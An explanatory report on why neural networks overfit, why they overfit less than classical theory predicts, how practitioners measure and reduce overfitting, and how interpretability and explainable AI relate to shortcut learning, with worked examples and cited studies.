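# Overfitting and interpretability in neural networks, and what explainable AI does about them

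## What do overfitting and interpretability mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Nearly every use of a neural network involves two difficulties. Overfitting roughly means that a network does well on the examples that shaped it but badly on everything afterwards. The interpretability problem is that it is hard for anyone, including the network's makers, to tell how it gets from an input to an answer. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the answers of such systems understandable to people. People also hope it will help with overfitting.

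### Networks and training

A network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. In an example from Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters as a list of 784 values. The list then passes through a series of layers, each consisting of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The commonest such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer, with input x, a table of weights W and constants b, the output is

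max(0, Wx + b)

and the next layer takes that output as its own input. The last layer yields the answer, for instance a probability that the picture shows a cat.

Without the nonlinear step, a stack of fifty layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The nonlinear step lets the network form a surface made of many flat pieces joined at kinks, and enough flat pieces can come close to a very complicated shape. Freeborn writes that, taken literally, networks "really are sophisticated curve fitters". A first layer of 100 neurons on those 784 pixels already has 78,400 weights, and large networks have billions.

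A training algorithm sets these weights automatically. It starts with random weights and a collection of examples labeled with the right answers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. No step refers specifically to cats, so any weights that lower the loss will do, whatever the reason they work.

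A low loss on the training examples may mean very little, so practitioners first split their data at random into three parts. They use the training data to set the weights, the validation data to choose among candidate networks, say of different sizes, and the test data to estimate how well the chosen network does, ideally only once, at the very end. They need separate test data because a developer who picks the best of fifty networks by their scores on one set of pictures is picking partly for luck on those pictures, so the winner's score tends to be too high. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, raises the same worry about the test data: "if we overfit the test data, how would we ever know?" The textbook also acknowledges that practice is less tidy, since researchers reuse the same test sets for years and the book's own experiments have validation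 data but no true test data.

### Overfitting in the narrow sense

The training error is the average loss over the training examples. The generalisation error is the average loss over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. In practice, it is estimated by the test error, which is the average loss over a finite set of examples not used in training. This estimate is fair because the weights are fixed before the test examples are used, whereas training adjusts the weights to make the training error small. The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the training error. Overfitting in the narrow sense means fitting chance features of the training sample, so that the error on new data from the same source is clearly higher than the training error.

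Four invented networks show how this looks in numbers, with error here simply the share of wrong answers:

| Network | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, too small for the task | 24% | 25% | 1 point |
| B, medium-sized | 7% | 9% | 2 points |
| C, large, with few examples | 0% | 19% | 19 points |
| D, large, with many examples | 0% | 6% | 6 points |

Network A underfits because it does badly on its training data and hardly any worse on new data. Network C clearly overfits. The extreme form of overfitting is pure memorisation, where a model stores particular training examples instead of learning a pattern they share. A lookup table that held every training picture with its label would have no training error but could only guess the label of a new picture. Dive into Deep Learning compares this to a student who memorises the answers to last year's exam.

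Network D overfits more than B by this definition, but it is still the network to use because it makes the fewest mistakes on new pictures. The best networks often do far better on their training data than on other data. The gap between training and test error therefore matters only to the extent that closing it would lower the test error. Size alone doesn't determine how well a network does on new data either, since test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a network grows (double descent, which the next section explains).

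### Shortcuts and distribution shift

All of this assumes that the training examples and the new examples are drawn independently from the same source. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Without this assumption or a substitute, we can't infer anything from test error about how a model will perform in use.

The data a model receives in use often differs from the data it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the everyday example of online shops, where new products arrive and tastes change from day to day. He also mentions credit scoring, where applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, without becoming more likely to repay.

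A shift between the collected data and real use may do no harm if the cues that a network relies on still predict the answer. Problems arise when the network relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the collected data but not in real use. Relying on a shortcut is overfitting in the broad sense.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Someone trains a network to tell cats from dogs, using equal numbers of pictures of each. Every picture has a small coloured patch in one corner, which is red on 95% of the cat pictures and blue on the rest, with the colours reversed for dogs. If the network uses only the patch, it gets 5% of the training pictures wrong. The test pictures are drawn at random from the same collection, so the patch matches the label about as often and the test error is also about 5%. There is no gap between the two errors, so the network hasn't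 overfitted in the narrow sense. Users then send in their own photographs, which have no patches. The network gives the same answer for all of them and is wrong half the time.

Suppose a second network recognizes the animal itself and has a 6% error rate both on the test and in use. The patch network has a lower test error, 5%, so a developer who chooses by test error will release the wrong network. This happens even if the developer leaves the test data unused until the last moment, as textbooks advise. Ten times as many test pictures from the same collection would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

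The test data does contain evidence that the patch network relies on the patch. One test picture in twenty has the misleading colour, and the network gets all of those wrong and all the others right. Anyone who sorted the pictures by patch would see this immediately. But a photograph has many properties, and only someone who already suspected the patch would sort by it. If the patch had always matched the label, sorting would not have helped either.

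In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) tried such a toy example on a real network, training it to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when position no longer went with shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task, because the stars and moons differed in shape, position and the number of white pixels, the moons being smaller. As long as all the pictures come from one source, tests cannot distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training data shows which one the experimenters intended.

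Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" only for rules that fail on a test from the same source as the training data, and treat shortcuts as something else. Some networks pass ordinary tests but misclassify imperceptibly altered images, and Lipton similarly writes that this "isn't overfitting in the classical sense". The broad sense is therefore looser than theirs, but it is reasonable because in both cases the network has fitted the data somebody happened to collect at the expense of the task.

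Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the use, too. If every picture the network ever received came with its patch, reading the patch would be a perfectly sensible way to do the job. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". No calculation on the dataset alone can settle the question, then; somebody has to know what the network is for. (Real cases, from hospital scans to text, come up in a later section.)

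### Interpretability and the kinds of explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. The patch network's developer has all its weights, but they are a poor substitute for that understanding, so inspecting them may not reveal the problem. In the final draft of their technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguish a "closed box", from which one can obtain only the outputs, from an "opaque box", which does not hold its criteria in an intelligible form. They note that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, so a network can be opaque even to someone who has all its weights.

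Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. A short decision tree is a list of questions that anyone can follow to the answer, and a linear regression with five inputs has five coefficients to read. How easy a model is to follow depends more on its size than on its type. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, would call only the simplest models entirely interpretable, and Lipton points out that a deep enough tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

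The alternative is a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Some post hoc methods only change a model's inputs and observe its outputs, so they work on any model. Others examine the internals of a particular kind of model, such as the activations (output values) of a network's neurons. The distinction between built-in and post hoc interpretability is not sharp. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, counts as interpretable, but most readers need to do some further arithmetic to use its coefficients, and that arithmetic is arguably a post hoc method.

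Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single output, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour in general. For the patch network, a local explanation might be that painting over the red patch in one picture lowers the probability of "cat" from 95% to 50%. For a global explanation, the developer could shuffle the patches at random among all the test pictures, which would raise the error from 5% to 50%. If she then put the patches back and shuffled the animals instead, the error would stay at 5%. A local explanation does not show how the network treats other pictures, and an average over all pictures can hide a small group that the network treats differently.

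The field uses its terms inconsistently. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds no consensus on how it relates to explainability. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework that the US standards institute published in 2023, explainability is about how a system reached a decision and interpretability is about why. The survey by Mersha, Lam and colleagues, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reverses these definitions. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collect many more, including Miller's, which equates the two words, and Rudin's, which contrasts them. For Rudin, an interpretable model has a constrained form from the outset, while "explaining" means building a second model to account for a black box. Seven of the 15 practitioners and researchers interviewed for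 *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) thought the words were interchangeable. ISO/IEC concede "a certain terminological inconsistency" and put everything under "explainability".

In this report, interpretability has the meaning given above, an explanation is any account of how a model arrives at its outputs, and explainable AI is the name of the field. "Explainability" has no separate meaning here.

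### How the two problems meet

Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when good performance on a test set does not guarantee good results in the real world. The patch network is an example. Its test error gives the developer no reason to suspect that the network relies on the wrong thing, and she cannot check unless she can see what it relies on.

Mersha and colleagues go further and write that explanation methods help developers prevent overfitting. These methods are not obviously needed for overfitting in the narrow sense, since comparing the error on training data with the error on new data already reveals it. The case for them is stronger with shortcuts, where both errors can be low. Even then, an explanation is useful only if it is true of the model, a property known as faithfulness, which must be tested separately. If a method highlighted the cat's ears while the network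 was relying on the patch, the developer would be worse off than with no explanation, because it would confirm what she expected.

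## Why do neural networks overfit, and why less than expected?

Long before deep learning, statisticians worked out why models overfit. Today's networks often have more weights than training examples, so by the statisticians' account they should do far worse on new data than they do.

### The classical account

Suppose the quantity to predict is y = f(x) + noise, where f is the true relationship and the noise averages zero with variance σ². Training turns a random sample of such data into a fitted function f̂, and another sample would have produced a different f̂. If E stands for the average over all the samples one might have drawn, the expected squared error on a new observation at x is

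σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var[f̂(x)]

The σ² term is noise that no model can predict. The middle term is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the fits from countless samples, usually because the model is too rigid to follow f. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the fit changes from sample to sample.

An invented example gives the sizes. The truth is the straight line y = x, and the data are six points at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with noise of variance 1. Someone fits polynomials of three different degrees by least squares and predicts y at x = 0.5:

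| Polynomial | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1 coefficient) | 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 5.17 |
| Straight line (2 coefficients) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Fifth degree (6 coefficients) | 1 | 0 | 2.52 | 3.52 |

The fifth-degree polynomial passes through all six points, so its training error is zero. Averaged over many noisy samples, its fits would also match the true line. But any single fit follows the noise in its six points and swings away from the line between them. As a model gets more flexible, its bias falls and its variance rises, so test error follows a U-shaped curve, and the classical advice is to choose the flexibility that gives the lowest test error.

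Learning theory leads to similar advice for classifiers. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, define the capacity of a class of models as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way (the VC dimension). The model with the lowest training error on n examples has a test error at most roughly √(capacity / n) above that of the best model in the class. Capacity usually grows with the number of weights, so once the weights outnumber the examples, the square root is about 1 or more and the guarantee is useless. The remedies are a smaller model or regularisation, which means anything in training that favours simpler solutions.

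### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on the usual data and then again after replacing every training label with a random one. They changed nothing else. Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, where guessing is right 10% of the time. These are the accuracies without weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero) or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the pictures):

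| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test pictures right. Networks also fitted the CIFAR-10 labels when random pixels replaced the pictures. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

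It was surprising how easily ordinary training found weights that fit 50,000 random labels. The network had over a million weights, so it was expected that it could in principle store that many labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each, which comes to 102,352 weights for their CIFAR-10 pictures. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a training procedure confined to simple functions would have failed on the random labels. This counts against an earlier explanation of good test results, which supposed that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can express, so that the classical guarantee still applies to that subset.

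The other candidate explanation was explicit regularisation, which helped but was not essential. Weight decay and augmentation together raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised accuracy more, from 59.80% to 77.84%, but accuracy without them was still hundreds of times better than guessing.

The networks in this experiment did overfit, although people sometimes retell it as if they had not. Inception's gap on the true labels was 14 points and the fully connected network's was nearly 48, even though the two had similar numbers of weights and the same perfect training score. There are also weights that fit every training picture but do no better than guessing on the rest, which would make the gap 90 points. We need to explain why the actual gaps were smaller than that, and why Inception did so much better than the fully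 connected network.

The experiment contradicted a rule of thumb people had drawn from the theory, that an enormous model with a perfect fit to its training data does poorly on new data. It did not refute any theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that low capacity is necessary only for a guarantee that holds for any data, and a large model may still do well on data that happen to suit it.

### Double descent

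If size alone does not make a model generalize poorly, the U-shaped curve of test error against model size must be incomplete. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues drew attention to the rest of the curve. As models grow, test error falls, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces this observation back to at least 1989.

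Even polynomial fits can produce this effect. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fit curves to n noisy samples using the first p Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree, and increase p step by step.

While p is smaller than n, the classical account holds. More terms first reduce the bias and later inflate the variance.

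When p equals n, exactly one combination of the polynomials passes through all the samples, so the fitting procedure returns that combination, however extreme its coefficients are.

When p is larger than n, infinitely many combinations pass through all the samples, and the training algorithm determines which one results. For linear models like this one, gradient descent starting from zero finds the combination with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Zhang and colleagues show that this happens because every update adds a multiple of some training example to the coefficients, so they are always a weighted sum of the training examples. Only one such sum fits all the labels, and it is also the smallest solution.

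A case with a single training example shows why this lowers the error. Suppose the true answer is always 0, but noise has made the recorded answer 1. A linear model with one weight can only just fit this example. If the input feature is 0.1, the weight has to be 10, and a new example whose feature is 1 gets a prediction of 10. Now give the model 100 features, each either +1 or −1. The smallest weights that fit are +0.01 or −0.01 each. On a new example with random signs, the weighted features mostly cancel, leaving a prediction of around 0.1 in size. Both models fit the noise perfectly, but the larger one spreads it across many small weights, so it has little effect on new predictions. With thousands of examples and equally many weights, the extra error at the peak comes from the combinations of features that the sample covers worst.

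Spreading the fit across many features would also dilute a real pattern if the fitting method favored none of them. In the polynomial example, it favors small coefficients. High-degree Legendre polynomials are smaller on average and need larger coefficients to have the same effect, so favoring small coefficients means favoring low degrees. The low-degree terms fit the shape of the curve, and the high-degree terms fit the leftover noise. Lavie and colleagues varied the strength of this preference and found that it changed the test error above the threshold but made no difference below it, where the data alone determine the fit.

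Deep networks can also show double descent over the course of training. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after giving about 30% of the training pictures wrong labels. For its first 100 passes through the data, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled pictures. It then began to learn the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000. After that the test loss fell again, even though the network by then fitted the wrong labels well. The two smaller networks were trained for ten times as many passes and eventually fitted the training data just as closely, but they showed no second descent. A near-perfect fit is therefore not enough to cause the second descent, and Kubo and colleagues write that nobody fully understands the mechanism.

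### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies overfitting by how much harm fitting the noise does. It considers what happens to the test error as the number of training examples grows without limit while a fixed share of the labels stays wrong. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest that any model could achieve. It is catastrophic if the error approaches that of random guessing or, when the task is to predict a number, grows without bound. It is tempered if the error settles in between, leaving the model less accurate than it could be but still useful.

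Copying the label of the most similar training example leads to tempered overfitting. If 10% of the labels are wrong, this method will be wrong on about 10% of new cases, even with a billion examples. Forcing a polynomial through every point leads to catastrophic overfitting. For overfitting to be benign, a method that fits its data perfectly has to follow the true function almost everywhere and depart from it only in narrow spikes around the mislabelled points.

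Mallinar and colleagues found that deep networks trained to a perfect fit are tempered. They trained image networks to tell animals from vehicles after flipping a share of the labels, and more data did not remove the damage. Across their classification tasks, test error ended up rising by about one percentage point for each extra point of flipped labels, much as it would for the label-copying method. When they stopped training at the best moment, before the network fitted the noise, the error came close to zero as the data grew. The datasets were of moderate size at most.

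This seems to contradict several proofs that overfitting can be benign, but those proofs mostly concern problems with many input features relative to the number of examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed and add examples. Many writers also use "benign overfitting" more loosely, for any model that fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data. Zhang's Inception network is benign in this sense, though a network of the same kind may well be tempered under the strict definition.

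Mallinar and colleagues calculated the outcome for kernel regression, a simpler method that very wide networks come to resemble. It predicts from the training labels, weighting them according to how similar a new input is to each training input. A perfect fit is tempered if similarity falls off with distance d as exp(−d), and catastrophic if it falls off as exp(−d²), which favours smooth functions much more strongly. In either case, adding a little regularisation, so that the method no longer fits the noise exactly, makes the result benign.

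### Wilson's argument that none of this is peculiar to neural networks

Wilson thinks the mystery comes from looking at the wrong theories. The classical way to prevent overfitting is to forbid complicated models. He recommends allowing them but making them expensive, which he calls a soft inductive bias: a flexible model with a preference, short of a prohibition, for simple solutions. His running example is a polynomial of very high degree, with coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, trained to minimise

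misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

The penalty on a coefficient grows with its degree j. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on the linear term and 32,768 if it is on the fifteenth-degree term. If the data lie on a line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a line, although the model could also produce many curves through the same points. If the data are pure noise and the misfit carries enough weight in the sum, the model uses the high-degree terms despite their penalty and fits the noise. Wilson shows a 150th-degree polynomial doing both, the same behaviour that seemed odd in neural networks. In another test, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as ordinary second-degree and fifteenth-degree polynomials on three problems, whatever the number of examples.

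Neural networks have no such explicit penalty, but Wilson argues that they behave as if they did. He cites measurements in which larger trained networks were easier to compress than smaller ones. He suspects this is because, as weights are added, the settings that fit the data and generalise well come to vastly outnumber those that fit it and generalise badly. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set that fitted the training data, and the results on new data were competitive with those of normal training. If he is right, the training algorithm's bias towards certain solutions helps but cannot be the main explanation.

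### A bound that depends on compressed size

Wilson also has an answer to the remark by Zhang and colleagues that nobody had found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". His measure is the size of the trained model after compression. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test risk ≤ training risk + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Risk means average loss, so the test risk is the generalisation error. C is the compressed size in bits, and n is the number of training examples.

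The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the probability that the training risk is below the true risk by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). But training chooses the model by looking at the data, so the margin has to hold for every possible model at once. We therefore divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all possible models in advance, giving larger shares to those with shorter descriptions. For a model with share P, the margin may fail with probability at most δP, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δP and solving for t gives the square root, because ln(1/P) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

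Suppose a model compresses to 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, and we want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The three terms in the numerator are 55,452, 23 and 3. With 1 million examples, the added term is √(55,477 / 2,000,000), or about 0.17. If the training error is zero, the error on new data from the same source is at most about 17%. With 50,000 examples, the added term is about 0.75, so the bound is of little use.

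The formula doesn't include the number of weights, but the bound is useful only if the network is compressed drastically. For Zhang's Inception network, stored at the usual 32 bits per weight, the added term would be about 19, which makes the bound useless because the error can't exceed 1. With 50,000 examples, reducing the term to 0.1 would require a model of about 180 bytes. Even so, Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a closely related bound in 2022 to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

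The bound also gives the correct result for the random-label networks. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so no network that reproduces them can be compressed below that size. The added term is therefore greater than 1, and the bound gives no guarantee about error on new data.

A preference for simple solutions protects against overfitting in the narrow sense, but not against shortcuts, because a shortcut such as "look at the colour in the corner" can be a very simple rule. Suppose the patch network from the previous section could be compressed to 100 bytes and had been trained on 1 million pictures. With a training error of 5% and an added term of under 2%, the bound would correctly limit its error on pictures from the same collection to about 7%, but its error on users' own photographs would still be 50%. Where the shortcut is simpler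 than the intended rule, a preference for simple solutions may favour overfitting in the broad sense.

### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think Wilson has explained little. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, and it limits the generalisation gap without any assumption that simple models are more likely to be true. In the newer accounts, simplicity is a property of one trained model and depends on the language used to describe it, so a model with a long description in one language may have a short one in another. Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar problem. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits for a linear method, the size of the smallest solution that fit the training data perfectly rose from about 220 to 390. This should mean a more complex model, yet the test error halved.

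Wilson responds to the point about language by arguing that translating between two programming languages adds at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside datasets that can run to terabytes. That is fair for very large datasets, but not for CIFAR-10. With 50,000 examples, an extra 2 kilobytes would raise the added term for a 1-kilobyte model from 0.24 to 0.41.

Wilson seems to be right that the bound is a theorem about individual models. If somebody fixes the code before seeing the data, a short description and a low training error guarantee a low test error on data from the same source. But the guarantee applies only after training has produced a model that is both accurate and compressible, and it doesn't explain why training on photographs produces one when training on random labels can't. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that any explanation must assume something about the data,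 for instance that the world, or the way people collect and label pictures of it, contains simple patterns. Wilson makes that assumption explicitly. He also calls it an open question why larger networks should be more compressible.

The kernel results also suggest a problem with Wilson's recipe for benign overfitting, which combines a flexible model, a requirement that it fit the data, and a preference for simplicity. Kernel regression with exp(−d²) has all three, and Wilson uses a model of this kind to reproduce Zhang's experiments with partly wrong labels. Yet Mallinar and colleagues show that it overfits catastrophically on noisy data once there are enough examples. The two findings are compatible, because more input dimensions delayed the catastrophic overfitting in Mallinar's experiments, and images have thousands of dimensions. But the recipe can't be sufficient as it stands, because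 the result also depends on the kind of simplicity preferred, the strength of that preference, and the amount of data.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept that networks favour simple functions and regard this as an important principle, but they want a different kind of theory, one that explains how training produces this preference. They expect the explanation to depend on particular properties of deep networks and natural data. They propose to find it as physicists would, by deriving and testing quantitative predictions about the course of training, an approach they call "learning mechanics". So far it has produced partial results, mostly for simplified networks. It is compatible with Wilson's claim that generalisation never needed rethinking, because a bound on the outcome of training does not explain how training reaches that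 outcome.

No theory currently tells someone training a network in advance when fitting the noise will start to do serious harm. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether some tasks make overfitting benign or catastrophic in perfectly fitted deep networks, and how the dimension of the data affects this. No one has proved why test error in their classification experiments rose by one percentage point for each percentage point of wrong labels.

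## How is overfitting measured and reduced in practice?

Because no theory predicts overfitting in advance, developers watch for it during training. After each pass through the training data (an epoch), they compute and plot the loss on the training data and on the validation data. If both losses are high and close together, the network underfits, and a larger network or longer training may help. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off or rises, the network is learning patterns that hold only for the training examples.

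Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image network on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Its accuracy on training and test images rose together until about epoch 20 and then separated, with training accuracy ending near 93% and test accuracy near 67%.

The curves can mislead someone who reads them too early. Kubo and colleagues' largest network recovered after its test loss had risen for thousands of epochs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that language models with strong weight decay improved much more slowly at first and overtook the others only near the end of training. Comparing those runs at the halfway point would have favored the worse model.

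### What the usual remedies do

The most reliable way to reduce overfitting is to train on more data. A coincidental pattern that holds across 100 pictures seldom holds across 100,000, so the network has fewer such patterns to fit.

Where new data is expensive, developers use augmentation. For example, they might mirror, crop or slightly recolour each picture while keeping its label. The exact pixels then change from one epoch to the next, so memorising them helps the network little. Developers have to choose changes that keep the label correct. Mirroring works for pictures of cats but not for letters, because it turns a "b" into a "d". Text offers fewer obvious changes of this kind. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) borrows some from diffusion language models, which learn to reconstruct text that is corrupted differently each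 time it is used. Diffusion models overfit repeated text markedly less than ordinary language models do.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each update:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × (correction from the data)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001, a weight that the data no longer affect keeps about 90% of its size after 1,000 updates if λ = 0.1, and about 4% if λ = 3.2. A weight stays large only if training examples keep reinforcing it, which happens far more often for a pattern that thousands of examples share than for an oddity of one example.

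Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), this stops neurons from adapting to one another in ways that store complicated patterns. If the network's memory of one picture depends on forty particular neurons, some of them will be off at nearly every step. After training, the network uses all its neurons.

Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training when the validation loss was lowest. It works because networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they learn the oddities of individual ones, such as the wrong labels in Kubo's experiment.

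An ensemble is a group of networks that a developer trains separately from different random starting weights and whose outputs the developer averages. Averaging partly cancels the mistakes that differ between networks, but not the ones they all share. In the classical bias-variance formula, this lowers the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. The drawback is that every answer requires running all the networks.

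Applying any remedy too strongly makes a network underfit, so developers try several strengths and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. The settings also interact. Kim and colleagues tuned learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay together, changing one at a time until no single change improved the result. When they instead used their smallest model's best weight decay for larger models, the loss no longer fell steadily with size.

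Choosing settings by validation loss does not stop a network from learning shortcuts, because the validation data contain them too. Augmentation could help in the cat-and-dog example. If the developer recoloured the corners of the images at random, the coloured patch would no longer predict the label, but she would first have to suspect that the network was using the patch.

### Memorisation can help

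Most of these remedies seem to work by preventing memorisation, and Becker and colleagues tested how far this is true. They gave every training picture an extra label, chosen at random from 100,000, and trained an extra output layer to predict it from the activations of the network's last internal layer. The rest of the network learned only from the true labels. Random labels follow no pattern, so the extra layer can predict them only if the activations still identify individual pictures. By the end of training on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of them correctly. On a smaller collection, CIFAR-100, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (which trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain) each lowered this score.

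Becker and colleagues then penalised the network directly for activations that revealed the random labels. On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy, even at small strengths. To find out why, they trained on fractions of ImageNet and found that the penalty helped only when the fraction was large.

Their explanation is that some kinds of example are rare in a small dataset. If the training data contain one hairless cat, remembering that picture may be the only way to recognise the next hairless cat. In a version of ImageNet where some classes have very few pictures, the penalised network could no longer predict those classes correctly. The penalty helped substantially where the experimenters had added wrong labels, which are not useful to remember. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but the results show that a high memorisation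 score alone is a poor reason to intervene, so the decision has to be based on the validation loss.

### When language models run short of text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

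A model trained on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, because every passage is new to it. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on training language models quadruples each year. Developers with computation to spare therefore train on the same text repeatedly. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that the first few repeats are nearly as good as fresh text and that later ones help less and less. Too many repeats make the model worse. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters (its weights and constants) on 200 million tokens, the validation loss rose again after too many epochs, while the training loss kept falling.

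Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to put a number on this harm. They had up to 1 billion parameters and trained for up to 16 epochs. The simplest of the resulting formulas for the validation loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, and R the number of extra epochs, which is zero if the model reads everything once. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little training text, counting repeated tokens as if they were new. These three terms make up the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for training without repetition. The last term is the new overfitting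 penalty. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the other constants to single-epoch runs, then measured how far longer runs fell short of the prediction, which gave P = 0.023.

A model with 500 million parameters, trained for five epochs on 250 million unique tokens, has a penalty of 0.023 × 4 × 2, or about 0.18. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty to 0.37. Halving the unique text has the same effect if the number of epochs stays at five, but a developer with half the text would usually repeat it twice as often to keep the same amount of training. Ten epochs on 125 million tokens give a penalty of 0.023 × 9 × 4, or 0.83.

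A fuller version with four constants fits the measurements more closely. In that version, doubling the model's size multiplies the penalty by about 2.5, and halving the unique text multiplies it by 1.8. Doubling the extra epochs multiplies it by 3.2, so each additional epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the fuller version with 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, which a developer can use for a larger model or for more epochs. The Chinchilla law predicted that 280 million parameters and 12 epochs would be best. A law that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which repeated text loses its value but never does harm, predicted 500 million parameters and 7 epochs. The new law predicted 700 million parameters and 5 epochs. The table breaks down the new law's prediction for each choice, calculated from its published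 constants and rounded. The floor, E, is 1.84 in every row.

| Parameters and epochs | Model too small | Too little text | Repetition penalty | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million, 12 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 3.19 | 3.23 | 25.31 |
| 500 million, 7 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 3.15 | 3.17 | 23.91 |
| 700 million, 5 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 3.14 | 3.13 | 22.90 |

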